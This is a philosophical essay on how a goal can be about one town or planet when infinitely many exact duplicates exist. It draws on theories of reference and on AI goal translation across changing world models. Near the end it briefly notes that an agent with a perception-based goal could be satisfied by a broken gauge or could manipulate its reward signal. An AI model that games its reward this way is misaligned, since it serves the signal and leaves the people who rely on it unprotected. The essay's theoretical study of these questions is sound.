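Limiting the search to a certain radius still requires an origin. Knobe and colleagues ask whether an art collector should be satisfied if her painting is the only one of its kind within $10^{100}$ parsecs (a parsec is about 3.3 light-years). That radius is tiny compared with Tegmark's estimates of the distance between duplicates, so "the only Harwick within $10^{100}$ parsecs of here" very probably fits just one town. Without "here" as the origin, the description "a Harwick with no other Harwick within $10^{100}$ parsecs" fits almost every Harwick.

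### What an edge or a centre would change

If the row instead began somewhere and ran only to the right, "the first place where ten heads in a row begin" would fit exactly one place, with probability one. The proof no longer works because the places differ in how many others lie to their left. The first has none, the second has one, and so on.

An edge in space might not be enough to distinguish one duplicate from another. If the universe ended at an infinite flat wall, you could slide everything along the wall without changing the statistics, and the same proof would show that no rule selects one town. No Harwick would be nearest the wall, because there would always be a slightly nearer one further along. A centre would work better, because two towns would almost never be at exactly the same distance from it. "The Harwick nearest the centre" would then fit one town, and one could number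 the others outwards from there, which would give every Harwick a finite qualitative description of its own. But Ruth wouldn't know which number was hers unless she could find the centre and survey the towns around it.

In the idealised version of eternal inflation, each bubble begins at a point, but no place inside it is the centre, because an observer on any piece of matter sees everything else flying away in the same way. Ellis and Stoeger object that a real bubble starts with some width. If the bubble's initial shape left a trace that varied from place to place, the statistics wouldn't be the same everywhere, and a rule might be able to use the trace to select one town.

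### Exact cycles

Some rows do have a symmetry, such as one whose tosses run heads, tails, tails, heads, tails, tails, and so on forever in both directions. Sliding this row three places leaves it unchanged. It has infinitely many places but only three serial numbers, and even a description of the entire row, as seen from one place, fits every third place equally well. Any qualitative rule that selects a place must also select the place three steps along, so no such rule can single out one place, and showing this takes no calculation of probabilities.

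A universe that repeats exactly along a line of time with no beginning or end has the same kind of symmetry, except that the shift is one cycle instead of three steps. The Harwicks in different cycles are therefore completely indiscernible. Black imagined the smallest example of such a symmetry, a universe containing only two exactly similar iron spheres.

A first cycle would break the symmetry, because "exactly two cycles came before this one" is a qualitative description that would fit only the third cycle. Without a first cycle, every cycle has one before it and one after it, so none can be numbered this way. Ancient reports leave some doubt about which version the Stoics held. Nemesius, quoted by Schapiro (2026) in *Eternal Recurrence and the Identity of Indiscernibles*, says the planets return to where they were "when the world was first formed". Read literally, this implies a first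 cycle.

The identity of indiscernibles is the thesis that no two things share all their qualitative properties. It is associated above all with Leibniz, although the Stoics also accepted it. If it is true, an exactly repeating universe without a first cycle can't contain two cycles, because they would share all their qualitative properties. There would be a single cycle, and time would be a circle. The thesis doesn't reduce the number of Harwicks in infinite space, because any two of them differ somewhere in their surroundings.

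The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Identity of Indiscernibles* entry also describes a stronger version, which requires any two things to differ in themselves and not merely in their surroundings. Even this version may not rule out the Harwicks in space, since they are only known to match within some tolerance, and a difference in the thousandth decimal place would be enough to satisfy it. Bernard Bolzano's argument for the stronger version resembles the argument about infinite surroundings. He held that two things can be exactly alike only if their surroundings affect them in exactly the same way, and that there are infinitely more ways for the surroundings to differ than to agree. The entry's objection is that something highly improbable can still be true.

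Because the Stoics accept the thesis, they face the difficulty that Eudemus noticed. If time is only a measure of change, as Schapiro takes the Stoics to believe, supposedly separate cycles happen at the same time and merge into one. One solution, which Schapiro attributes to Ricardo Salles, treats the order of time as basic, so that two identical battles of Austerlitz can happen at different times. In Schapiro's own solution, the Stoic god goes on thinking while fire destroys the world. At each transition, the god recognises that one cycle has ended and another is beginning, and these separate acts of recognition make the cycles separate.

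Schapiro concedes that the acts are identical in content, but says they differ by belonging to different transitions. But the transitions differ only if the cycles do, and the acts were supposed to explain how the cycles differ. If the god kept count, the cycles would really differ, but counting requires a first cycle or some other starting point. The god's memory would also change from one cycle to the next, so the universe, including the god, would never repeat exactly. Salles's solution avoids these problems but abandons the strict form of the thesis, since the cycles differ only in which stretch of time they occupy.

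Critics of the thesis can appeal to an argument by Adams, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with spheres. If there can be two spheres that differ only by one degree in temperature, there can surely be two that are exactly alike. The argument also applies to cycles. Suppose one oak leaf falls a second later in each cycle than in the one before. The cycles are then distinct, and time is a line. It would be strange if having the leaf fall at the same point in every cycle turned endless time into a circle with only one cycle in it. The encyclopedia reports the objection that anyone who doubts that exact twins are possible has no reason to infer them from near twins. That objection is fair, but defenders of the thesis must then explain why such a small change to a leaf would make such a large difference to time.

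Defenders can borrow Ian Hacking's reply about the spheres. The two spheres we imagine might be one sphere at a distance from itself, as in a space that closes up. Similarly, the many cycles we imagine might be one cycle that lies in its own future. According to the encyclopedia, Calosi and Varzi argue that this kind of reply may add nothing to a simple denial that indiscernible things can exist. The reply describes a consistent alternative but gives no reason to prefer it.

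## What makes a goal about this planet and not its duplicates

Descriptions alone can't tie Ruth's goal to one town, and it is tempting to conclude that nothing can. The argument for this has two premises:

- Qualitative facts about an agent and her surroundings fix what her goal is about.
- Ruth's duplicates and their surroundings match hers in all of these facts.

Ruth's goal is therefore about either every Harwick or none in particular. The same reasoning applies to someone who wants to keep this planet habitable. Differences in the Harwicks' infinite surroundings don't help to single one out. Such differences almost certainly exist, but they are too far away to have ever affected Ruth, and it would be odd if galaxies she will never see determined which town she was worried about.

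The conclusion is hard to believe because it implies that, if the duplicates exist, Ruth has never had a thought about her own mother and nobody else's. The duplicates existed long before she read her article. Openshaw (2018), in *Singular Representation*, calls it deeply unintuitive that our ability to think about ordinary things should depend on how repetitive the universe is. He quotes Gareth Evans, who imagined an exact duplicate of the solar system and held that our thoughts would still be about the same objects as they would be without it. That is a good reason to suspect a mistake in the argument, but it doesn't show where the mistake is. The premise to examine is that qualitative facts determine what a goal is about.

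### Facts outside the head

Kripke rejects the premise in *Naming and Necessity*, but he explains why it seems obvious. If two people have all the properties you have in mind, there seem to be no grounds for saying you are talking about one and not the other.

*The meaning of 'meaning'* (Putnam, 1975) gives the best-known argument that two people can have the same thoughts and feelings but refer to different things. It describes Twin Earth, a planet almost exactly like ours. The liquid that people there call "water" tastes like water and quenches thirst, but it has a long chemical formula that Putnam shortens to XYZ. In 1750 nobody on either planet knew this, so a man on Earth and his counterpart on Twin Earth could have had all the same thoughts and feelings. Yet the Earthman's word "water" referred to H₂O, and his counterpart's referred to XYZ. This is because people explain the word by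 pointing to samples and using it for whatever is the same liquid, and the two men's samples were different.

Another of Putnam's examples avoids the objection that the two men can't be duplicates because human bodies are mostly water. Putnam says he can't tell an elm from a beech, and he imagines a Twin Earth where the two words are switched. His molecule-for-molecule copy there says "elm" and means beech, because "elm" means beech in the community where the copy learned the word.

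These examples show that the facts inside a person's head don't fix what her words refer to. They don't show that qualitative facts in general fail to fix it, because H₂O and XYZ are qualitatively different substances, while the river in every Harwick is H₂O. But Ruth's thought gets its object in the same way as the thoughts in those examples, through contact. It is about the river she can see and has been piling sandbags against, and each of the other Ruths is in contact with a different river.

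Kripke gives a similar account of names. The only thing many people know about the logician Kurt Gödel is that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Suppose a man called Schmidt wrote the proof, and Gödel got hold of the manuscript after Schmidt died. The description would then fit Schmidt, but people who said "Gödel" would still be talking about Gödel, and would have a false belief about him. The name reaches them through a chain of speakers that began when Gödel's parents named their baby. In the same way, Ruth learned the name "Harwick" from her parents, who learned it from theirs, and so on back to the people who first used it for the place, all within the history of one town.

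We can now see what is wrong with the argument. Number the Ruths and their towns, and let $t$ be the relation that takes each Ruth to the town she is in contact with:

$$t(\text{Ruth}_1) = \text{Harwick}_1, \qquad t(\text{Ruth}_2) = \text{Harwick}_2, \qquad \ldots$$

Each Ruth is in contact with exactly one town of a certain kind. The Ruths share this qualitative fact, but it doesn't imply that they are all in contact with the same town, or that any of them is in contact with all the towns. Each Ruth also has a mother, and although the mothers match in every detail, each Ruth is the daughter of one particular mother. "Daughter of" is a qualitative relation, but which mother a Ruth has depends on which Ruth she is.

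This works even in a perfectly symmetrical universe such as Black's, which consists of two exactly similar spheres. Each sphere is at zero distance from itself and some distance from the other. So qualitative facts can determine that each Ruth's goal is about exactly one town, and how she is related to that town, without determining which town it is.

### One rule, many towns

Indexicals give the clearest examples of a shared rule that produces different referents. Kaplan (1989), in *Demonstratives*, distinguishes two things that we might mean by the meaning of a phrase. Its content is what it contributes to a claim on a particular occasion. Its character is the rule that determines the content from the context, such as who is speaking, where and when. For "I", the rule is roughly that the word refers to whoever is using it. If we write $C$ for the character of "this town must stay dry",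 then

$$C(\text{Ruth}_1\text{'s context}) = \text{Harwick}_1 \text{ must stay dry},$$

and the same $C$ applied to Ruth₂'s context gives a demand about Harwick₂.

Kaplan illustrates this with identical twins, Castor and Pollux, who grow up under exactly matching conditions, with small corrections whenever their brains begin to differ. They end up in the same psychological state, and each sincerely says, "My brother was born before I was." Pollux was born first, so Castor is right and Pollux is wrong, because each is talking about himself.

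The distinction also explains why all the Ruths behave alike. Kaplan borrows an example from the philosopher John Perry. If you and I each think "a bear is about to attack me", we are thinking about different people, but we both curl up and keep still. If we both think that the bear is about to attack *me*, we are thinking about the same person, but I curl up and you run for help. What people do depends on the character of their thoughts, and whether they succeed depends on the content. The Ruths' goals share one character but have infinitely many different contents. Every Ruth fills sandbags because she thinks "my town is about to flood", but if the river breaks through in only one Harwick, only that Ruth's goal fails.

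P. F. Strawson raised the worry about duplicates in *Individuals* (1959). Even if you are certain that only one thing in your sector of the universe fits a description, another sector might contain something else that fits it, and adding details about your own sector doesn't rule this out. He answered that the descriptions we use to identify things are never purely descriptive. They must eventually relate the thing to something we now perceive, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Peter Frederick Strawson* explains. You can think about James I as the king who came to the throne in 1603 because you can place that year by its distance from the present, in the history of the place where you are. A duplicate James I may also have come to his throne in a year called 1603, but he isn't part of that history.

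Strawson may have asked for more than is necessary. Openshaw argues that a creature's thoughts could concern its own region even if none of them referred to any particular thing, as long as the creature's location determined which region makes them true or false. "It's raining" is a rough example. It doesn't name a place, but rain on a distant planet doesn't make it true. A goal can likewise be local without containing a word like "this". If Ruth could think only "flood coming, keep the water out", her success would still depend on the water in her own town.

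### The jogger and the father

Knobe and colleagues describe a jogger whose concern is *de se*, meaning that it is essentially about herself. They think knowing about her duplicates may have little or no bearing on it.

The same goes for the father who comforts his crying daughter, although he is concerned about someone else. Knobe and colleagues extend the point to our civilization. If we fear a nuclear war because we value the particular people and institutions now on Earth, it shouldn't reassure us that infinitely many matching civilizations will survive.

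These examples don't explain how a local goal comes to be about a particular person or planet. The jogger's case is simple, because "I" always refers to the person thinking it. The father needs some contact with his daughter. He sees her, hears her crying, and has years of memories that she helped to cause. In ordinary life these connections all lead to the same girl, so he never has to ask which of them makes his goal about her.

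### Referring to a thing you couldn't pick out

If somebody showed Ruth films of two identical Harwicks and asked which was hers, she could only guess, and she might guess wrong. Her guess could be wrong only if one of the towns was already hers and she was already thinking about it. So she can know which town she wants to save even if she can't pick it out on film.

Evans defended what he called Russell's Principle, which holds that you can think about an object only if you can distinguish it from all other things. Sainsbury (2025), in *"Adequate Ideas" and Proper Names*, argues that this is too demanding. Suppose a lecturer tells beginners that David Hume was an eighteenth-century empiricist philosopher. The students can now use the name to refer to Hume, though they know hardly anything about him. Evans accepted this, but had to add that some of them might be unable to *think* about Hume.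 Sainsbury rejects that distinction, because a student who deliberately uses the name to refer to Hume intends something about him, and therefore thinks about him.

Evans described a stranger in a pub who overhears people discussing "Louis" and asks, "What did Louis do then?" The others mean Louis XIII of France. Evans saw little point in saying that the stranger was asking about that king, since nothing else the stranger was prepared to say or do would connect him to one Louis more than another. Sainsbury replies that the stranger is connected to Louis XIII, whether or not he knows it, because he is using the name as the others use it. Kripke likewise thinks that someone who knows only that Richard Feynman was "a physicist or something" can refer to him, even if they would have trouble telling him apart from the physicist Murray Gell-Mann.

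Ruth is in a better position than the stranger in the pub, because she can distinguish Harwick from every other town as the one she is in. Evans might have accepted this. According to Sainsbury, he thought that a statue is basically distinguished from other things by being a statue and occupying a certain place at a certain time. Places in infinite space can't be identified by their qualities alone, so Ruth has to locate Harwick relative to "here", but there is nothing wrong with doing so. If Evans required her to distinguish Harwick *without* using "here", nobody in an infinite universe could meet his requirement, and he would have to give up his own view about the duplicate solar system.

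### Things known only by description

Some goals concern things that have never affected the agent, or that the agent knows only by description. Kripke accepts that people sometimes fix a name's referent with a description. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier may have used "Neptune" to name whichever planet was disturbing the orbits of certain other planets, before anyone had identified it. The London police used "Jack the Ripper" for whoever had committed certain murders. Chrisley's *Singular Terms and Reference* quotes a purer case that Evans invented: "Let us call whoever invented the zip 'Julius'."

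Even if duplicates exist, the names of the planet and the murderer each refer to only one thing. Le Verrier's description mentioned particular planets that astronomers had watched for years, and the police were investigating particular deaths. A duplicate Neptune disturbs a duplicate Uranus, so it doesn't fit Le Verrier's description. "Julius" refers to one person only if we mean the person whose invention led to the zips on our own clothes. A description of anyone anywhere who invented a device of that kind would fit infinitely many people.

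In an infinite universe with duplicates of Earth, "the man who proved the incompleteness of arithmetic" doesn't pick out one person, because arithmetic is the same on every planet and each duplicate has its own prover. Kripke imagines someone alone in a room who decides that "Gödel" will mean whoever proved the theorem, and he says that nothing prevents this. But if that person resolves to put up a statue of the prover, his goal has no single subject unless he adds something like "on this planet".

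A description can pick out one thing the agent has had no causal contact with, as long as it also refers to something the agent *is* in contact with. "The nearest other Harwick to here" almost certainly fits exactly one town, since there is virtually no chance that two are equally near. Ruth could sincerely hope that this town stays dry, even though no signal has ever travelled between the two towns and she can do nothing to help. Her hope would still be about that one town, so a causal theory of reference goes too far if it requires contact with the referent itself.

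### People who don't exist yet

Parents make plans for children not yet conceived, who can't have caused anybody's thoughts. Sainsbury mentions that some names come from discussing what to call a baby before it exists. Suppose Ruth and her husband decide to call their first child Ada and start saving for her education. Infinitely many other couples are doing the same, but "our first child" can fit only a child of this couple. The causal connection here runs from the parents to the child, and it singles out one family just as well as a connection from an existing person to thoughts about them.

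But Ruth's goal isn't yet about a particular individual. If she conceives a month later, a different child will be born, and the savings will be for that child. Her plan would also make sense if she never had children. Her goal is about whoever fits a description, though only someone in her own family can fit it. After the birth, her goal will probably come to be about her particular child. If the hospital then gave her another couple's baby by mistake, she wouldn't think her plan had turned out to be about that baby.

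### An agent swapped without noticing

Suppose Ruth₁ and Ruth₂ switch places in their sleep, though physics doesn't allow it. Ruth₁ wakes in Harwick₂, notices nothing, and goes out to fill sandbags. When she looks at the river and thinks "this town must stay dry", "this town" refers to Harwick₂. But when she thinks "Harwick must stay dry", the name still refers to Harwick₁, where she learned it. She believes she has one goal, but she now has two, each about only one of the towns.

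Kripke describes a more ordinary mistake of this kind. If you see Jones raking leaves and take him for Smith, you may say "Smith is raking the leaves". In a sense you are referring to Jones, since he is the man you are watching, but "Smith" is still the name of Smith. If someone told you who he was, you would take the remark back. Similarly, if Ruth₁ found out about the swap, she would probably say that this town wasn't Harwick, or not *her* Harwick, and ask what was happening to the other one. She might also keep filling sandbags, because the people in front of her still need help.

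The answer becomes less clear with time. After thirty years, nearly all her memories and daily dealings will involve Harwick₂, and when she uses the name she will probably be referring to that town. This change doesn't happen on any particular day, and for some years in between, her goal may not be definitely about either town.

### Where there is no single referent

During those years, Ruth₁'s goal has no single referent, because her thoughts depend on two towns and neither is a better candidate for what she means. This failure is very rare, since Ruth can't ordinarily be in contact with two duplicates. In a universe that repeats exactly along an endless timeline, earlier cycles help cause later ones, but the causal chain behind the name "Harwick" still starts with the people who named the town in this cycle. Whether people in the next cycle are the same people as those in this one is a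 separate question.

On a causal account, a goal can also be about nothing. If a chance fluctuation produced a lone brain matching Ruth's, the brain would seem to remember Harwick, but no town would have caused that memory and nobody would have taught it the name, so its wish to save Harwick would be about no town. If a fluctuation produced an entire town instead, the new Ruth could look out of her window and think about *this* river, although her memories would still be of nothing.

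A goal most often fails to be about one planet rather than its duplicates when it is a description with no tie to any particular thing, as with the statue of the man who proved the theorem. This failure doesn't depend on unusual physics, and a goal written as a function of a world model can fail in the same way. In such cases, it is correct to argue that the goal is about all the duplicates or none in particular.

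### Whether the difference is too thin

Ruth can refer to one town and still have no good reason to prefer it. Similarly, if you point to one of two identical pebbles on a beach, your thought will be about that pebble, but this gives you no reason to care what happens to it. Openshaw quotes the philosopher F. H. Bradley, who took our pleasure in people who resemble those we love as a warning that "no love is in its essence individual".

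The swap makes this view more attractive. Afterwards, each town has a woman exactly like the one it lost, doing the same work. Apart from changes too small to measure, the only difference is which woman is where. If Ruth₁ objected to the swap, she couldn't point to any experience that anyone will have, or any feature of either town, that would have been better without it.

She could answer that her history gives her a reason, because she grew up in Harwick₁ and the people there looked after her. After the swap, she has no such history with anyone around her, even if nobody can tell. People often care about facts they might never discover. Most of us would mind if a friend had been faking affection for years, even if we were sure never to find out. The father can similarly say that he has raised this girl and not the others. Every other father has an equally good reason to care most about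 the girl he raised, so they can all be justified even though no two favour the same child.

This is a reasonable defence of caring more about one duplicate than another, but it works only for an agent whose history connects her to one of them. Someone with no connection to either town who could save only one would have no reason to choose Harwick₁ over Harwick₂. The defence also depends on why the agent cares. If she wants Earth to survive because her family lives here, her reason applies only to this planet. If she wants it to survive because it has coral reefs and music, her words may refer only to Earth, but her reason applies equally to every duplicate.

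## How a written goal widens to cover every duplicate

Ruth's goal is about one town because she lives there and deals with it every day. A goal written for a machine may have only its wording to connect it to a town. Suppose Harwick's flood committee buys a program to run the sluice gates. The program's world model contains one entry for Harwick, and its goal is a utility function, which scores every possible outcome. This one gives between 0 and 10 points, depending on how much of Harwick stays dry.

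The program then switches to a better model, in which three towns exactly fit the entry for Harwick. (The example uses three because infinitely many would be harder to follow.) Nobody has edited the goal, but it now fits three towns instead of one.

The program's next step depends on how the programmer wrote the line that looks up Harwick's score. The line might add up the scores of all the matching entries, average them, or take the first match. If it takes the first match, the program will serve whichever town is listed first. With only one entry, all these versions return the same number, so the programmer had no reason to think about the choice, and no test with the old model could have shown a difference.

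When a goal fits too many things, an agent can go on computing scores as before, so the problem is harder to notice than in the example de Blanc uses to introduce such crises. In that example, an agent that knows only classical physics has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which it works out from the movement of atoms. It then adopts a quantum model in which atoms aren't clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. The goal now fits nothing in the model, so the agent can't compute a score.

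De Blanc suggests that programmers could draw up a range of possible models and translate the goal into each before turning the agent on. That would expose the problem with Harwick only if one of the models contained duplicates.

### Matching two models by their predictions

De Blanc's method of translation works on models with finitely many hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a new state with certain probabilities, and that state fixes the probabilities of what the agent observes. The old goal $U$ gives a score to each state of the old model. The method looks for a map $\phi$ that takes each state $s$ of the new model to the old state it most resembles, and then uses the old score:

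$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = U(\phi(s)).$$

If $\phi$ divides a new state between several old ones, the new score is the average of theirs.

To find $\phi$, the method also uses a second map, from the old model to the new one. The method translates a new state into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there, and translates the result back. This result should match the new model's direct prediction as closely as possible. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models' predictions of what the agent will observe should also match. A formula adds up the mismatches, and a computer searches for the pair of maps with the smallest total.

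De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. The agent can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five places. The best of ten searches matched left end to left end and right end to right end, and split the new middle place about equally between the two old middle places. The agent therefore still heads for the right end, as most people would expect.

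Suppose instead the agent learns that there are three identical corridors with four places each, and that no door connects them. The right ends of all three look the same and respond identically to every action, so the method matches all of them with the old right end and gives each the full score. If the designer cared about the corridor in which the agent started, the new goal no longer singles it out. An agent that later found a door would have no reason to prefer its own corridor to the next one.

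A better search wouldn't help. De Blanc requires $\phi$ to depend only on the structure of the two models and not on how anyone has labelled the states. This is a sensible rule, since a programmer's numbering shouldn't affect what is worth doing. But exchanging two duplicates changes nothing except labels, so if $\sigma$ is such an exchange,

$$U(\phi(\sigma(s))) = U(\phi(s)).$$

If the new model represents only the condition of each of the three Harwicks, an outcome where the first is dry and the other two are flooded must get the same score as one where only the second is dry. No goal about one particular town can meet this requirement.

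The method can keep the goal local if each state also records which town the agent is in. Exchanging two towns then moves the agent too, so a goal about "the town the agent is in" satisfies the rule about labels. Recording the agent's town also improves predictions. When all three towns match, $\phi$ can use any of them. When only the second is flooded, the old model gives the right observations only if $\phi$ uses the town that the agent can see.

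But the laws of physics don't specify where the agent is. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021), the AI researchers Kosoy and Appel call the missing information a bridge rule. It specifies the agent's location in the universe and how the physical state there produces the agent's observations. In a universe with duplicates, each duplicate has its own bridge rule, and all these rules fit everything the agent has observed. The agent therefore can't tell from its past observations which duplicate it is.

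### Three towns and five translations

Suppose the flood program has two options. Option P gives the three Harwicks scores of 10, 0 and 0, and option Q gives them 4, 4 and 4. How one program could affect three distant towns doesn't matter yet. The program could translate its old goal in at least five ways:

| What the goal becomes | Score of P | Score of Q | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| This copy, if it is the first | 10 | 4 | P |
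| This copy, if it is the second or third | 0 | 4 | Q |
| The sum of all copies | 10 | 12 | Q |
| The mean of all copies | 3.3 | 4 | Q |
| The best-off copy | 10 | 4 | P |
| The worst-off copy | 0 | 4 | Q |

If only the first town existed, P would score 10 and Q would score 4 under all five translations, so every version of the program would choose P. The committee therefore can't tell from the program's past choices which version it bought. If it never considered that there might be a second Harwick, remembering what it meant won't settle the matter either.

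Kosoy and Appel describe a similar problem for an agent whose goal is to make as much diamond as possible. A designer could define diamond by its everyday physical and chemical properties or by its molecular structure. The two definitions may apply to the same material in our universe but to different materials in another, as in the Twin Earth thought experiment. Kosoy and Appel think that neither definition is the right one and that the designer has to choose.

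When the number of towns is fixed, the option with the highest sum also has the highest mean. This may not hold if an option creates another town. Suppose option R gives the three towns 4 each and adds a fourth town that scores 1. Adding the fourth town raises the sum from 12 to 13 but lowers the mean from 4 to 3.25.

Scoring the goal by the best-off planet corresponds to "at least one planet that fits stays habitable", and scoring it by the worst-off planet corresponds to "every planet that fits stays habitable". So in an infinite universe, neither score gives the program any reason to move a sluice gate. Using the sum or the mean raises other problems with infinity.

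We can compare several of the translations by giving the towns weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ that add up to one. Option Q then scores 4 whatever the weights are, and P scores $10w_1$, so P is better exactly when

$$w_1 > 0.4.$$

The value of $w_1$ is 1 for a program whose goal covers only the first town, 0 for one whose goal covers only the second, and 1/3 for the mean.

A program that cares only about its own town also gives each town a weight of 1/3 if it doesn't know which town it is in and thinks the three equally likely. It will choose Q, as a program that maximizes the mean would. If it then learns that it is in the first town, it will switch to P. So an agent with a local goal can act as though it had a wide one as long as it doesn't know which duplicate it is.

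In *Anthropic decision theory*, Armstrong (2011) looks for the correct decision in problems of this kind instead of first calculating how likely the agent is to be each copy. He finds that agents' decisions depend on whether they are selfish or altruistic towards each other. On this approach, a designer can't leave the choice of translation to probability theory.

### Theories that choose a translation

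Kosoy and Appel's theory counts exact duplicates once. To avoid bridge rules, they attach value to computations instead of physical things. A universe's score depends on which computations run in it, and for a selfish agent the relevant computation is its own program. A second machine that runs exactly the same program with the same inputs therefore adds nothing to the score.

Kosoy and Appel write that when copies have diverged, "the best-off copy determines the loss". This follows from their theory's mathematical requirement that running more computations never makes an outcome worse. They apply the same reasoning to copies of an important part of the world, so it would cover a goal about a town or a planet. An agent that judged outcomes this way would choose P.

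Kosoy and Appel find the consequences odd. Making extra copies of yourself would always be beneficial, however badly most of them fared, and your death would always be the worst possible outcome. Duplicates would also make a selfish agent reckless. It would prefer a one-in-a-million chance of an outcome worth 10 to a certain outcome worth 4, because if endlessly many copies took the gamble, some would win. They suggest several possible explanations, including that something is wrong with the theory.

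*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) removes the restriction. The best-off rule is now only one of many ways a selfish agent with several copies can value them. This makes the theory more plausible, but the designer now has to choose the translation because the mathematics no longer determines it.

Kosoy also proposed widening goals on purpose, in *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions*. The example is an agent in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The agent's goal is to produce gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid. Kosoy wants the agent to be able to pursue this goal without assuming that the whole universe is a Game of Life, so the new goal counts gliders wherever part of the universe can be decoded as a Game of Life, with more weight on simpler decodings. A similar treatment of human values would cover anything that decodes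 simply into a person, including a computer simulation of a brain, so every Harwick would count.

The weights also make remote places count for less, because they take longer to describe. Kosoy defends this by arguing that Boltzmann brains would otherwise dominate the total. In a comment on the proposal, Wei Dai, who has written widely on decision theory, agrees that some penalty is needed but questions this one. In a universe with endless time, it would make an agent care much more about a moment with a short description than about another moment roughly as far in the future, and Dai doubts that being easy to describe is a reason to care more about a moment.

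Kosoy's weights also need a starting point. The model universes in the proposal are endless strings of binary digits, each with a first digit to measure from. Infinite space has no such point, as far as anyone knows, so the proposal doesn't determine which Harwick should get the most weight.

### Three designs for a selfish agent

Wei Dai (2011), in *Where do selfish values come from?*, comes to the same difficulty from ordinary human selfishness. People seem to care about themselves more than others, but nobody is born with a detailed self-description in their brain. How could a goal come to favour one individual? Dai lists three ways to design an agent with such a goal:

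- The agent's utility depends only on its own perceptions.
- The agent's utility depends on the state of the world, and its designer builds in a fixed and detailed description of the agent.
- The agent starts out caring about everyone. Each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

However detailed the fixed description is, it fits every duplicate of the agent, so an agent with this design would care as much about its duplicates as about itself.

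The design that narrows with each observation can single out one person among eight billion, but not among infinitely many. If each observation excludes half the people who are left, 33 observations are enough to get from eight billion to one. Starting with infinitely many people, the agent would still have infinitely many left after 33 million observations. Ruth's duplicates have seen everything she has seen, including the article. Some will drop out tomorrow, when their rivers do something different from hers, but infinitely many others will still see what she sees. Her concern would therefore narrow no further than the class of her duplicates.

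An agent's goal stays local if its utility depends on its own perceptions. Dai and de Blanc both give the example of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which maximises the values arriving in its reward channel. Learning about duplicates doesn't change AIXI's goal, because their rewards arrive in other channels.

But a goal about perceptions isn't about Harwick itself. If the flood program's goal were to receive "dry" readings from its gauges, a broken gauge that always read "dry" would satisfy it as well as a dry town. De Blanc rejects such goals because a reward signal only stands in for the changes a designer wants, and the agent may manipulate it. A commenter on Wei Dai's post makes the same point about people. You can care how many ducks are on a pond near your childhood home, even if you can't see it. If you cared only about how many ducks you *thought* there were, you might as well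 take a drug that changed your belief.

Dai describes another problem, which arises when the agent is about to be copied. Suppose one of the two copies will have to choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. If you are equally likely to wake up as either, you would now prefer the copy that chooses to be generous, because this gives you one unit on average instead of half a unit. But a copy that cares only about its own perceptions will take the one unit for itself. So before the copying, you would want to turn yourself into a different kind of agent.

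Dai says an agent with this fault isn't reflectively consistent. The design that narrows the agent's concern has the same fault. In his example, a stranger tosses a coin and asks you for money if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the stranger gives you a larger sum, but only if you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, you would want to be someone who pays on tails. After seeing tails, an agent with either design refuses to pay.

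An agent could remove the fault by freezing its values, which means replacing them with a fixed description of what it cares about now. Dai thinks people may have done something like this. But if an agent cared only about its own perceptions, freezing would replace its connection to one body with a description that fits endlessly many bodies, so the agent could widen its goal while trying to preserve it.

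### Anchoring the goal

A reply to Dai's post suggests that a selfish agent doesn't need a description of itself, because it can point to itself instead. The reply compares this to a file offset, a number that tells a computer how far into its storage some data begins. The number still leads to the same data if you move the whole computer, because the data moves with it, but it leads to different data if you copy only the number to another computer.

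The flood committee could anchor its goal in this way by referring to "the town whose river moves this gauge" instead of describing Harwick. The score would depend on the town, not on the gauge's reading, so a broken gauge would be a reason for repairs. The duplicate programs would all contain the same line of code, but each would work for its own town, as each Ruth does. In the example with three towns, a program that knew it was in the first would choose P, and one that knew it was in the second would choose Q.

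A goal can be anchored to the agent's present sensors, as in "the town whose river moves this gauge", or to its causal past, as in "the town where engineers first switched on this machine". Both descriptions refer to the same town until somebody moves the machine. If the committee sells it to a town in the next valley, a program with the sensor anchor will start protecting the new town, while one with the historical anchor will treat the new town's sluice gates as a means of helping Harwick. The buyers would prefer the sensor anchor, but a committee lending out its machine for the summer might prefer the historical one.

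Sensor anchors are easier to fool than historical ones. If someone connected the gauge to a tank of water in a laboratory, a goal about the "river" that moves the gauge would be about the tank. The historical anchor would still be tied to Harwick, because nobody can change where engineers first switched the machine on. But the program has to rely on its records of that past, and someone could alter them. It would then protect the wrong town, even though its goal still referred to Harwick.

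Either anchor requires the program's model to include the machine itself, which isn't possible for every agent. According to another commenter on Dai's post, AIXI can't find itself in its own model of the universe. It considers only universes that a computer could simulate, and no computer could run AIXI. It can have a goal about its inputs, but not about the town it is in.

### Copies and successors

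Anchors become ambiguous when somebody copies the agent. Suppose an engineer copies the flood program onto a new machine in the next valley. With a sensor anchor, each program looks after the town around it. With a historical anchor, the designer has to say whether "this" refers to the machine or the program, because the new machine has never been in Harwick, but the program on it has, and its records go back to the day the committee installed it. If someone could copy the whole town along with the machine, that choice still wouldn't settle which town the goal refers to, because both would match the program's history equally well.

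Dai's copying case gives a selfish agent a reason to care about both of its future copies, since it may wake up as either. This reason doesn't apply to distant duplicates that have existed all along. An agent that knows which town it is in can't expect to wake up in another, so it can accept Dai's argument about copying and still keep a local goal.

A similar problem arises when an agent builds a successor. One commenter asks Dai what happens if a selfish agent writes a more powerful AI to look after it. The agent can't just copy its own goal into the new AI, because the words may then refer to something else. If the flood program gave the words "the town I am in" to a successor in a data centre 500 miles away, the successor would protect the town around the data centre. If it gave a description of Harwick instead, the successor's goal would cover every duplicate of the town.

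A program that builds a successor has to reword the goal to keep it the same, for example as "the town my maker was in when it built me". This works because the maker is part of the successor's causal past. A third-generation program would need to refer back through two makers, and so on, much as a name passes from speaker to speaker. If one generation stored a description of the town instead of a link to its maker, every later generation would inherit a goal that covers every duplicate of the town. Tests on Earth wouldn't reveal this, because only one town on Earth fits the description.

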